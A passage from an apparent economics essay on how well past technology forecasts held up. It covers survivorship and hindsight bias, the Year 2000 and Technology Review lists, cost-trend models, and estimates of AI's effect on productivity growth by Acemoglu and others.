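Even this sample leaves out failed products, since all 36 found a market. The study therefore shows how often pioneers fail when their product succeeds, but not how often the product itself fails. The difference matters for growth because the economy gained from microwave ovens whichever company sold them. Counting every bankrupt pioneer as a failed innovation would make innovation look less productive than it is.

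### Following everything from the start

Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, avoided selecting for success by tracking every new word in *The New York Times*. They counted 662,868 strings of letters that first appeared between 1990 and 2006, including "iPod", "eBay" and many misspellings. Most of these strings never caught on. They then tested whether a word that became more common one year kept rising the next, after allowing for its age, its earlier popularity and competition from other words.

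In the full sample, a recent rise in a word's use predicted about 21% fewer mentions than for an otherwise similar word whose use had not changed. Denrell and Kovács then repeated the analysis with only the 977 words that had become popular and later faded, the kind of case that fashion researchers usually study. In this smaller sample, a recent rise predicted about 12% more mentions. Restricting the sample to these words reversed the result, although the second estimate is only weakly significant.

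Words are much easier to create than technologies, so these percentages don't apply to inventions. But technology analysts often make the same kind of inference when they treat rapid early progress as a sign of more to come. If they learned that rule from technologies that became important, they may have learned it from a sample in which early progress almost had to continue.

Denrell and Kovács kept the misspellings because they did not trust themselves to judge, years later, which words could have become popular. Historians of technology have the same difficulty. Someone who now lists the promising technologies of 1990 will remember the web more easily than a rival system that disappeared, and may decide that the rival was never promising.

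An unbiased sample therefore needs a list of candidates compiled before the outcomes were known. Old patent registers and forecasts written at the time can supply one. Researchers must then follow every item, including those that vanished, and decide beforehand what counts as success. Cost records need the same care, because people stop recording the price of a product that nobody makes.

The choice of list also determines what researchers can learn from it. They can use a list of technologies that experts considered promising to measure how often the experts were too hopeful. To measure how much growth came from technologies the experts missed, they would need to compare the list with everything that later contributed to growth.

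An example shows why both comparisons are necessary. Suppose that in 1990 a panel lists 20 technologies and expects each to add 0.05 percentage points to annual growth over the next 30 years, for a total of one point. Four of them add 0.1 points each and the other 16 add nothing. Technologies the panel never mentioned add another 0.5 points.

| | Panel's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four listed technologies that succeeded | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
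| Sixteen listed technologies that failed | 0.8 points | 0 points |
| Technologies missing from the list | 0 points | 0.5 points |
| Total | 1.0 point | 0.9 points |

A historian who studied only the technologies that succeeded would find that the panel predicted 0.2 points of growth from them and they delivered 0.9. The panel would seem far too pessimistic, even though its forecast of total growth was slightly too high.

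## Hindsight bias and the recorded accuracy of technology forecasts

Several researchers have taken predictions written years or decades earlier and checked every one, including those that never came true. This avoids survivorship bias and also hindsight bias, which is hard to remove any other way.

### Measuring hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in three experiments in a 1975 paper, reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and divided a probability of 100% among four possible outcomes. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew how to fight in mountains. The British commanders were used to plains, and all but one suffered minor defeats.

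Some students got only this passage, while others got an extra sentence saying how the war had ended. That sentence had four versions, one for each possible outcome, so three were false. The table shows the average answers of the students who did the experiment in English.

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
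| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Hearing about an outcome made it seem more likely, even when the report was false. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and students' estimates of the reported outcome's probability rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed that the British had won gave more weight to British officers learning caution after early defeats than did those who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

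Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because outcomes carry information. Someone who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, might put their chances in a fifth at 50%. If the Gurkhas win that war, 60% is a reasonable estimate for the next one. Hindsight bias is the mistaken belief that one would have said 60% before the fifth war.

The other two experiments tested for this mistake. When 80 students who knew an outcome tried to answer as if they didn't, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Historians face the same task when they ask what people in 1950 could have known about computers.

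Asking forecasters what they predicted is an unreliable way to measure their accuracy. In one study, people estimated the chances that various events would happen during President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months after the visits, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

Later research leaves the size of the bias uncertain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of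 only 0.12.

People may also be better at correcting for the bias than the 1975 results suggest. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it a probability of 59%, but lowered this to 49% when asked to judge as if they did not know it. However, Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias appears in many real settings, including the evaluation of patents, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. A dated forecast avoids this dispute because nobody has to reconstruct what the forecaster thought.

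### Famous predictions, wrong and right

Collections of bad predictions usually consist of statements with known dates, but the editors chose them for being wrong. Suppose experts make 1,000 predictions about technology and 900 come true. An editor can still fill a book with the 100 failures. The editor could have published the same book if only 100 predictions had come true, so readers can't tell from it how often experts are right.

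Some of the best-known failed forecasts are not genuine. Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", but nobody has found a record of it from that time. IBM's archivists think it grew out of a speech to shareholders in April 1953 by his son, Thomas Watson Jr. The younger Watson said that IBM had shown the plans for one model, the 701, which rented for at least $12,000 a month, to about 20 organisations. The company had expected five orders and got 18.

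The documented forecast was about one expensive machine and one sales trip, and it was too low by a factor of 3.6. The famous quotation makes the error look far more ridiculous than the speech does, but Rosenberg's milder claim, that the elder Watson did not expect a large market for computers, doesn't depend on the quotation.

Famous correct predictions are a selected sample too. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, asked whether people who correctly predict a surprising success are good forecasters. They used two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. Economists who were more often right about extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall.

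Suppose productivity grows by 2% in nine years out of ten and by 4% in the other. A cautious economist predicts 2% every year, and a bold one predicts 4%. Only the bold economist foresees the boom, and may become famous for it. But the bold economist's average error is 1.8 percentage points, nine times the cautious economist's 0.2.

A correct extreme prediction can come from real inside knowledge or from poor judgement, so we can't tell from David Sarnoff's prediction about radio whether he was a good forecaster. We would need to see the rest of his predictions, including the dull ones.

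### Will the invention arrive?

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it.

Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself. Rosenberg's cases suggest the same, but he chose them for their importance, whereas Wise counted both failed and successful predictions. Wise found that people who predicted things would stay the same were as accurate as those who predicted change, although a reader of famous blunders would have expected the sceptics to do much worse.

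The best-known list of later predictions is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The book named 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts judge how many had arrived on time.

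*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight panellists rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one so wrong that they wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many applications for lasers. The entry on communication mentioned lasers and "light pipes", which is a fair description of optical fibre. Kahn and Wiener wrote this 14 years before the telecommunications book that, according to Rosenberg, ignored optical fibre. The four worst-rated forecasts were two kinds of human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and nuclear explosives for jobs such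 as mining and excavation.

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half at most in any other field. Bell Labs' abstract of the study lists eight of these other fields, including health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. Albright thinks computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling and its capabilities rising in 1967, and both trends continued. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after he knew which trends had lasted. Airliners had also been getting faster for decades before 1967, but most later ones were no faster.

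Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the opinions that these innovations were very likely. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, with odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave every item on the main list a probability above 83%. If so, they expected at least 83 of the 100 innovations to occur, and about 45 did.

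Vague wording may explain part of the gap. The panellists disagreed, for example, about whether a prediction of new techniques for keeping fit had come true. Hines, a professional futurist who graded the same list alone, judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and that another 25% were close, so a generous grader could report a success rate of 74%.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined a broader sample of 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, drawn from 16 reports including *The Year 2000*. The rule for success was stricter, because the event had to happen close to the predicted date. For example, if a forecast made in 1990 gave 2000 as the date, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

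Forecasts that extended a trend were more accurate than expert opinions, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, which is evidence against a general bias towards pessimism. The test is imperfect because a researcher can calculate the error in a date only if the event has happened. It therefore leaves out predicted events that never occurred, most of which would presumably count as cases of too much optimism.

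### A medical panel that gave probabilities

Kahn and Wiener called all 100 of their innovations very likely. In 2001, panels of American doctors and scientists tried a more careful method, at the request of the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. They discussed possible innovations, then estimated each one's chance of being in widespread use within 20 years. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, had new panels, including some of the original members, review the forecasts for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. The new panels judged 15 of the 17 forecasts close to correct or at least correct in direction.

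The scoring rules were lenient. A forecast that gave an innovation a low chance counted as close to correct if the innovation had not arrived but researchers were still working on the idea. All five Alzheimer's forecasts passed, although none of the five innovations had arrived or seemed likely to by 2021. The original panel had given each a 30% or 40% chance, which adds up to 1.8 expected arrivals. If the five were independent, there would be an 11% chance that none arrived, so the panel was either somewhat too optimistic or unlucky.

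The heart panel did not share some of the optimism of its time. A journal article in 2000 called angiogenesis, the growing of new blood vessels, a "breakthrough technology". The panel gave it only a 10% chance of replacing existing procedures to restore blood flow, and it has not replaced them. Another article that year predicted that mechanical or pig hearts would be commonplace by 2009.

In its worst forecast, the panel gave magnetic resonance scans a 100% chance of replacing coronary catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries. As with television, the forecasters were right about the function but not the mechanism. By 2018, some specialist hospitals were using scans instead of catheterisation, but they used a different kind of scan.

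The reviewers found three breakthroughs that the original panels had missed: brain scans that show the proteins associated with Alzheimer's, heart valves that surgeons can insert through a blood vessel, and pacemakers that coordinate the heart's chambers. Shekelle and Goldman suspect that the panels lacked the right specialists. The Alzheimer's panel had no imaging expert, and the heart panel had no cardiologist who specialised in procedures done through blood vessels. Both gaps are easier to notice now that we know which breakthroughs the panels missed.

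Many of the 15 good forecasts were correct predictions that something would probably not happen, so they are a poor comparison for the three omissions. The original panels gave only five innovations, all for heart disease, a chance of 50% or more, and the reviewers accepted three of those forecasts as right or nearly right. By this count, the panels missed about as many breakthroughs as they correctly rated at 50% or more.

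### How large will the market be?

To forecast growth, an economist needs to know how much an invention will matter as well as whether it will exist. The magazine *Technology Review*, published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named ten emerging technologies in 2001 and ten more each year from 2003, and said that they would soon have a "profound impact on the economy". Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up sales figures, mostly for 2015, for the 40 technologies on the first four lists. He also looked for successful technologies that the magazine had never listed.

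| Annual sales | Technologies listed from 2001 to 2005 | Technologies never listed |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | 3 |
| $50–100 billion | 0 | 1 |
| $10–50 billion | 3 | 4 |
| $1–10 billion | 8 | Not counted |
| Under $1 billion | 21 | Not counted |
| Too broad to measure | 7 | Not counted |

The magazine's four large successes were data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. The eight it missed were smartphones, cloud computing, the internet of things (everyday objects with network connections), tablet computers, social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable devices. Smartphones alone had sales of $400 billion.

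Funk blames the editors' view of how innovation works. The editors consulted experts who seem to have been mostly university researchers, and many of their choices, such as metabolomics and synthetic biology, sound like research fields. The technologies they missed were products that companies built from parts that were already improving quickly. Smartphones became practical when processors, memory and displays were good and cheap enough, and cloud computing needed fast internet connections. The magazine's four large successes depended on the same improvements. Funk thinks forecasters should follow such parts and ask what new products they will make possible.

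His explanation fits the cases, but he chose it after seeing them. He suggests testing it on new forecasts, which would be much better evidence. The test itself has several other limits:

- **The missed technologies are a selected sample.** Funk found them in the business press after they had succeeded and says that the list is incomplete. It can show that the magazine missed important technologies, but not what share of them it missed.
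- **Sales are a poor measure of economic effect.** Social networking had sales of about $24 billion, but a free service can affect people far more than its sales suggest. A product can also have large sales mainly because it replaced an older one.
- **The cutoff was early.** Natural language processing, which the magazine listed in 2001, had sales of only $1–5 billion in Funk's data. That field later produced chatbots such as ChatGPT. Funk argues that a forecast is of little use if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true, but economists often need to look further ahead.
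- **Naming winners is hard.** Suppose there were 1,000 plausible technologies in 2001, and 12 of them would pass $10 billion. A random list of 40 would include about 0.5 of the 12 on average. The magazine found four, about eight times as many.

Funk also compares the magazine's 10% success rate with Kahn and Wiener's rate of more than 40%. The comparison is unfair to the magazine because its predictions counted as successes only if the innovations reached $10 billion in sales, while Kahn and Wiener's counted if the innovations arrived at all.

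Investors have a stronger reason to estimate size correctly, since they lose money if they are wrong. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf obtained the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm gave start-ups when the firm first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only about 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation.

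The partners may still have had skill, since they had already rejected most applicants and the scores cover only the companies that passed. Height, similarly, is a weak predictor of success among professional basketball players, although it strongly predicts who becomes one. But the result suggests that even well-informed investors can't tell which of several promising companies will become very large.

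### How fast will costs fall?

Forecasts of cost can be tested much more thoroughly, because many technologies have a price for every year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simple model, a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + average yearly change + random shock

The model uses logarithms so that it describes percentage changes. The "drift" is the average yearly change, such as a fall of 10%. The walk is random because each year also brings a shock, whose effect doesn't fade. Suppose a shortage of materials pushes the cost of solar panels 20% above its trend. A forecaster who draws a straight line through past costs expects the cost to return to that line. In a random walk, the cost resumes its usual 10% yearly decline from the higher level.

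The model also predicts how quickly forecasts get worse. If a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and looks *t* years ahead, then in the simplest version:

average squared error = (t + t²/m) × average squared yearly shock

The *t* term comes from the accumulation of shocks, and the *t²/m* term arises because the forecaster has only estimated the drift, so any error in that estimate repeats every year. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in multiples of a typical yearly shock.

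| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For every possible starting date in the past, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts. They were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, but a version that allows for this fitted well.

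For solar panels, the model uses an average price fall of about 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013, which gives a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, in 2013 dollars. The model also gives a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, and a 95% range from about 2 cents to more than a dollar per watt. The cost is predictable in the sense that the forecaster knows how wrong the forecast is likely to be.

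This success may partly reflect which technologies were in the sample. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly because they were available, and people rarely publish long price records for products that failed early. Many of the series are for industrial chemicals such as polystyrene, which had large markets. Technologies that lasted are therefore probably over-represented.

Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One of these was American nuclear power, whose costs rose. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole history, which no forecaster could have known at the time. Someone in 1970 who expected nuclear power to become cheaper would have made a large error that the test leaves out. The results did not change much when they removed various technologies from the sample, but that can't show how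 adding back the 13 would affect them. The safest conclusion is that costs are fairly predictable for technologies that are already on the market and keep improving.

Progress in performance can be less smooth than these averages suggest. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million records of electronic components from distributors' catalogues. They followed the best products on sale for each capability, such as memory chip speed. In a detailed sample of 29 capabilities, 78% of the periods of substantial advance lasted only one year. This pattern can be invisible in a long-run average, since ten years of steady 7% improvement produce almost the same total as one sudden doubling.

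M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict when the next advance would come for 204 capabilities. One model used only the past record of the best products. Another added 20 facts about the market, including how many products were on sale and how strongly manufacturers competed. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at 20–30%, advances happened only 11% of the time. The catalogues contain no sales figures or information about what customers needed, so better market data might still help. But a forecaster can't assume that knowing more about a market will help predict when its technology will improve.

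Predicting a technology's effect on growth requires forecasting its share of total spending as well as its cost. Economists can approximate its contribution to productivity growth by multiplying its yearly cost reduction by that share. If a product makes up 0.1% of spending and becomes 10% cheaper each year, it adds about 0.01 percentage points a year. If its share rises to 2%, the same price decline adds 0.2 points. A cost forecast gives only the 10%. The share depends on how many uses people find for the product and how much they buy as it gets cheaper.

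### Which predictions have proved reliable

The evidence is strongest for cost and weakest for economic size.

| What people tried to predict | Record so far |
|---|---|
| Existence | Albright's panel accepted fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" innovations, but about 80% in computing and communication. The medical panels did better by giving probabilities. |
| Use | Forecasters foresaw some broad uses, such as computers in business. Wise found that they predicted effects less well than the technology itself. |
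| Cost | Trends were fairly reliable for technologies already on sale and improving, with wide but measurable errors. |
| Economic size | *Technology Review* listed four technologies with sales above $10 billion and missed at least eight. Venture investors' scores said little about later returns. |

These records support the unforeseen-innovation argument's claim that lists of promising technologies leave out important ones, but they don't show that the lists predict too little in total. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations failed to arrive on time, and 21 of the 33 *Technology Review* choices that Funk could measure had sales below $1 billion. A forecaster who had expected every listed technology to matter would have made large errors in both directions, overestimating many of them and missing important ones that weren't listed. Other evidence doesn't suggest that forecasters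 are generally too pessimistic either. Farmer and Lafond found that, over long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than their model predicted, and professional forecasts of world growth ten years ahead have recently been too high.

To find out whether the errors cancel, researchers would need old forecasts that predicted how much each technology would contribute to growth. Neither Kahn and Wiener's list nor *Technology Review*'s included such figures.

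## What economic forecasts of AI count and leave out

Unlike Kahn and Wiener, economists who write about AI estimate how much it will add to growth. They usually divide the economy into tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice, and estimate how much AI will save on each. The tasks come from an inventory of work that people already do, so this method is a modern version of adding up visible opportunities.

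### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. Each task's cost reduction is multiplied by the task's share of the economy, and the sum over all tasks is the total effect on productivity. The theorem applies to small improvements in a competitive economy.

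Acemoglu needed four numbers:

1. Tasks that account for 20% of American wages are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do more than half of the work in them. This figure comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks.
2. Firms will find AI profitable for 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI will cut labour costs in those tasks by 27%. This is the average from two studies, in which office workers wrote 40% faster with ChatGPT and customer-service agents worked 14% faster with an AI assistant.
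4. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs where these tasks occur, so total costs will fall by 14.4%.

Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving gives the result:

TFP gain over ten years = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is a level effect that adds about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth while it lasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that the April 2024 draft put the gain at 0.71%. Some economists still cite that older figure.

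Acemoglu considers even 0.66% an upper limit. He classified 27% of the exposed work as hard for AI to learn because success depends on context and is difficult to measure, as in diagnosing a patient. If AI saves only 7% of labour costs in these hard tasks, the total gain falls to 0.53%. Nobody had measured savings in such tasks, so the 7% is a guess. GDP would rise more than TFP, by 0.9% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

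### What has happened to the inputs since 2024

All four inputs were assumptions made in 2024, and some were weak even then. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied it to every kind of AI because he had no other source, and conceded that this was "not an innocuous step". The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

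A different reading of the same data doubles the exposure figure. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to tasks in which AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu took the score to mean exactly 50% and left those tasks out. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a forecast from the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, includes these tasks and finds that 40% of the economy is exposed. With that figure and Acemoglu's other three inputs, the gain would be 1.3%.

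Data on actual use now exist as well. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, estimates that AI was affecting 14% of the economy's tasks by mid-2026. It assumes that people used AI for those tasks about 10% of the time, so AI was involved in 1.4% of all work, and that each use brought a saving of roughly 26% to 36%. By the paper's formula, which is close to Acemoglu's, AI had already raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.4%, about half of what Acemoglu expected by the mid-2030s.

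This effect is calculated rather than measured. The 14% comes from records of how people use one product, Anthropic's Claude, and the 10% is a judgement informed by surveys of firms. The effect would be too small to stand out in the official figures, which show ordinary TFP growth in 2025. But if the inputs are roughly right, Acemoglu's total is probably too low even for the tasks on his list.

In a June 2026 interview, Acemoglu still expected AI to raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over a decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He argued that most research on AI and productivity looks at easy, well-defined tasks, and that huge gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any task a person can.

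### Why new products have no weight

Hulten's theorem weights each task by its share of today's economy. A product that doesn't exist yet has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the total, however valuable it turns out to be. Arnon acknowledges that the Penn Wharton projection does not account for "the emergence of new products and labor tasks" that result from AI. He says it also leaves out changes in product quality and the effect of AI on innovation, either of which could raise or lower the estimate.

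Acemoglu used only the gains in speed from the writing experiment and the customer-service study, and left out changes in quality. In the writing experiment, ChatGPT saved time and also raised graders' quality scores by 18%. In the customer-service study, quality fell slightly, though the change was not statistically significant.

He also left out faster scientific discovery because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Tyler Cowen objected in a Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that if many of the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, the paper is misleading even if its wording is defensible. Cowen also asked how gains from "new science" differ from TFP growth.

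Korinek and colleagues do include faster research, and find that it matters little by 2030. Even in their most extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because physical work still slows research and new ideas take decades to accumulate. They say this is probably a lower bound, because their model omits some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

The omissions therefore matter more in longer forecasts. Arnon projects that AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Leaving out new products may be tolerable in a ten-year forecast, but leaving them out of a fifty-year forecast amounts to assuming that AI will lead to no valuable new product in that time.

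### What a new product is worth

The gain from a new product is partly a matter of consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. Consider a household that spends $50,000 a year. Ten years from now, it spends 5% of that, or $2,500, on products that don't exist today, and it would have paid up to $3,000 for them. The surplus is $500, which is 20% of its spending on new products and 1% of its total spending:

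gain = 5% × 20% = 1%

If every household gained as much, the benefit would exceed Acemoglu's 0.66% TFP gain, which he regards as the right measure of what AI adds to consumers' welfare. But the 5% and 20% are invented, and halving both would reduce the household's gain to 0.25%. The calculation also leaves out any surplus the household used to get from products it has stopped buying, and it attributes every new product to AI, although some would have appeared anyway.

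A gain in welfare is also different from a gain in measured GDP. The $2,500 the household spends counts towards GDP, but so would the restaurant meals it might otherwise have bought with that money. Nobody pays the $500, so sales figures don't include it. Statisticians could record part of the $500 as a fall in prices, but they usually start tracking a product's price only after the product has gone on sale.

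Some new products raise measured GDP, especially those that firms buy to produce more with the same workers. Omitting new products could therefore make a GDP forecast too low, by either more or less than 1%. A forecaster could also be right about GDP but miss most of the benefit of new products, as Mokyr thinks happens with digital goods.

### Acemoglu's reasons for leaving them out

Acemoglu accepts that new products and tasks mattered a great deal for electricity and the internet. He told Lichtenberg that new tasks are the "real pathway" to AI that makes workers more valuable. His paper gives the example of an electrician who gets reliable, immediate advice on a fault that would otherwise need a specialist.

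He gives three reasons for excluding such gains from his estimate. First, they are hard to measure, and the studies he used do not cover them. Second, useful new tasks are unlikely to appear quickly because AI companies are focusing on automation and on making money from personal data. Third, the better outcomes may require new institutions and regulations.

The first reason is convenience, as Acemoglu admits. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks where people's new tasks will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet". That we can name few of these tasks today is, by itself, weak evidence that they won't come. His point about companies' priorities is better evidence, because it concerns what they are trying to build. But a company's plans are an uncertain guide to how people will use its technology, as with radio, which Marconi tried to sell for private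 messages and which was later used for broadcasting.

Acemoglu also warns that some new tasks will do harm. AI can make advertising more manipulative, social media more addictive and cyberattacks more effective. These activities earn revenue, so they increase GDP while making people worse off.

To estimate the size of the problem, he used an experiment in which students put a value on TikTok and Instagram. Given that everyone else was using the platforms, the average student would have paid about $53 a month to keep using them. But students would also have paid about $19 a month for everyone they knew, themselves included, to stop. Acemoglu concluded that each $53 of revenue comes with a net loss to users of $19, or 36 cents per dollar. He then assumed that harmful new activities might earn 2% of GDP:

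change in welfare = 2% × −0.36 = −0.72%

GDP would appear to rise by 2% while people lost the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. Acemoglu calls this estimate "very speculative", and the 2% is probably too high, because it roughly equals the combined revenue of the largest social media and search companies plus spending on cyberattacks and defences, and much of that activity is useful. Still, a 0.72% loss would cancel most of the 1% gain in the household example, so leaving out new products does not necessarily make an estimate of welfare too low.

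### How much work is new

Changes in job titles give a rough idea of how much a list of existing tasks can miss. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024) traced the job titles in American census records between 1940 and 2018. About 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. If the change was steady, about 11% of workers at any time would have been in kinds of job that did not exist ten years earlier. A task-based forecast made in 1940 would have left out most of the work that Americans were doing in 2018.

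The 60% figure doesn't measure how much output came from new products or how much they raised productivity. A new job title may describe a slightly more specialised version of an old job. The figure also reflects all the changes over those 78 years, including rising incomes and an ageing population, whereas a forecast of AI's effects should include only the changes that AI causes.

Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks appeared about as fast as old ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. AI could reduce this ratio further if it can do the new tasks too. Korinek and colleagues therefore try three ratios for the period to 2030: one new task for every two that AI automates, one for every four, and none.

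A forecast can include new tasks and still omit the gain from new products. In one such model, a new task gives people work but adds no new kind of product that buyers might want. Creating more of these tasks lowers GDP in the model, because people do work that additional machines and computers would otherwise have done.

### Forecasts that don't need a list

Other economists include unknown products indirectly. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made two estimates in 2024. One uses Acemoglu's formula and leaves out the same things as his estimate. Cunningham gives their middle estimate as 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The results differ because Aghion and Bunel chose different inputs, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains.

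For their second estimate, they assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did, so they don't need a list of tasks. If AI resembles the digital technologies that spread in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, it will add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it resembles electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3. These figures include the effects of new products and reorganised factories, as far as the statistics recorded them, so the estimate allows for similar effects from AI without anyone having to identify them in advance.

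The comparison uses two hugely successful technologies, so it has the survivorship bias that Pástor and Veronesi's model illustrates. AI has already spread much further than a typical new technology, which makes the comparison more reasonable but doesn't show which of the two AI will resemble. The timing is also a problem, because the electricity-sized gain in Cunningham's summary begins in 2024, while electricity took decades to raise productivity.

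In a 2023 article, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek simply added an allowance for innovation. They supposed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 18% over ten years. They then permanently added one percentage point to annual growth for further innovation from AI. Over 20 years that point compounds to about 22%, more than the 18% gain from existing work. The allowance is at least explicit, so readers who disagree with it can replace it.

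Models of full automation use a different assumption. Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation they require. AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially as computing power grows. What happens next depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity:

- If it has no maximum, some tasks always remain for people, and the economy carries on much as before.
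- If AI reaches the maximum within 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year. Wages fall by about 85%, because machines can replace workers everywhere.

A forecaster doesn't need to know what the economy will produce, because in the model AI will be able to do the work whatever the product is. But the forecaster does have to decide whether the maximum exists and when AI will reach it, and a list of today's jobs can't settle either question.

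GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, connects investment in computing power to automation and then to growth. With its standard settings, world economic growth reaches 30% a year by 2035. The key assumptions are how much computing power it would take to automate all work and how much people will invest to get it. The model calculates that the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, which is close to American GDP. Ege Erdil, its lead author, said he did not expect 30% growth over the next ten years. Epoch designed GATE to show how the parts of the process interact, and the 30% figure is better read as a consequence of the assumptions than as a forecast.

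### The range in 2026

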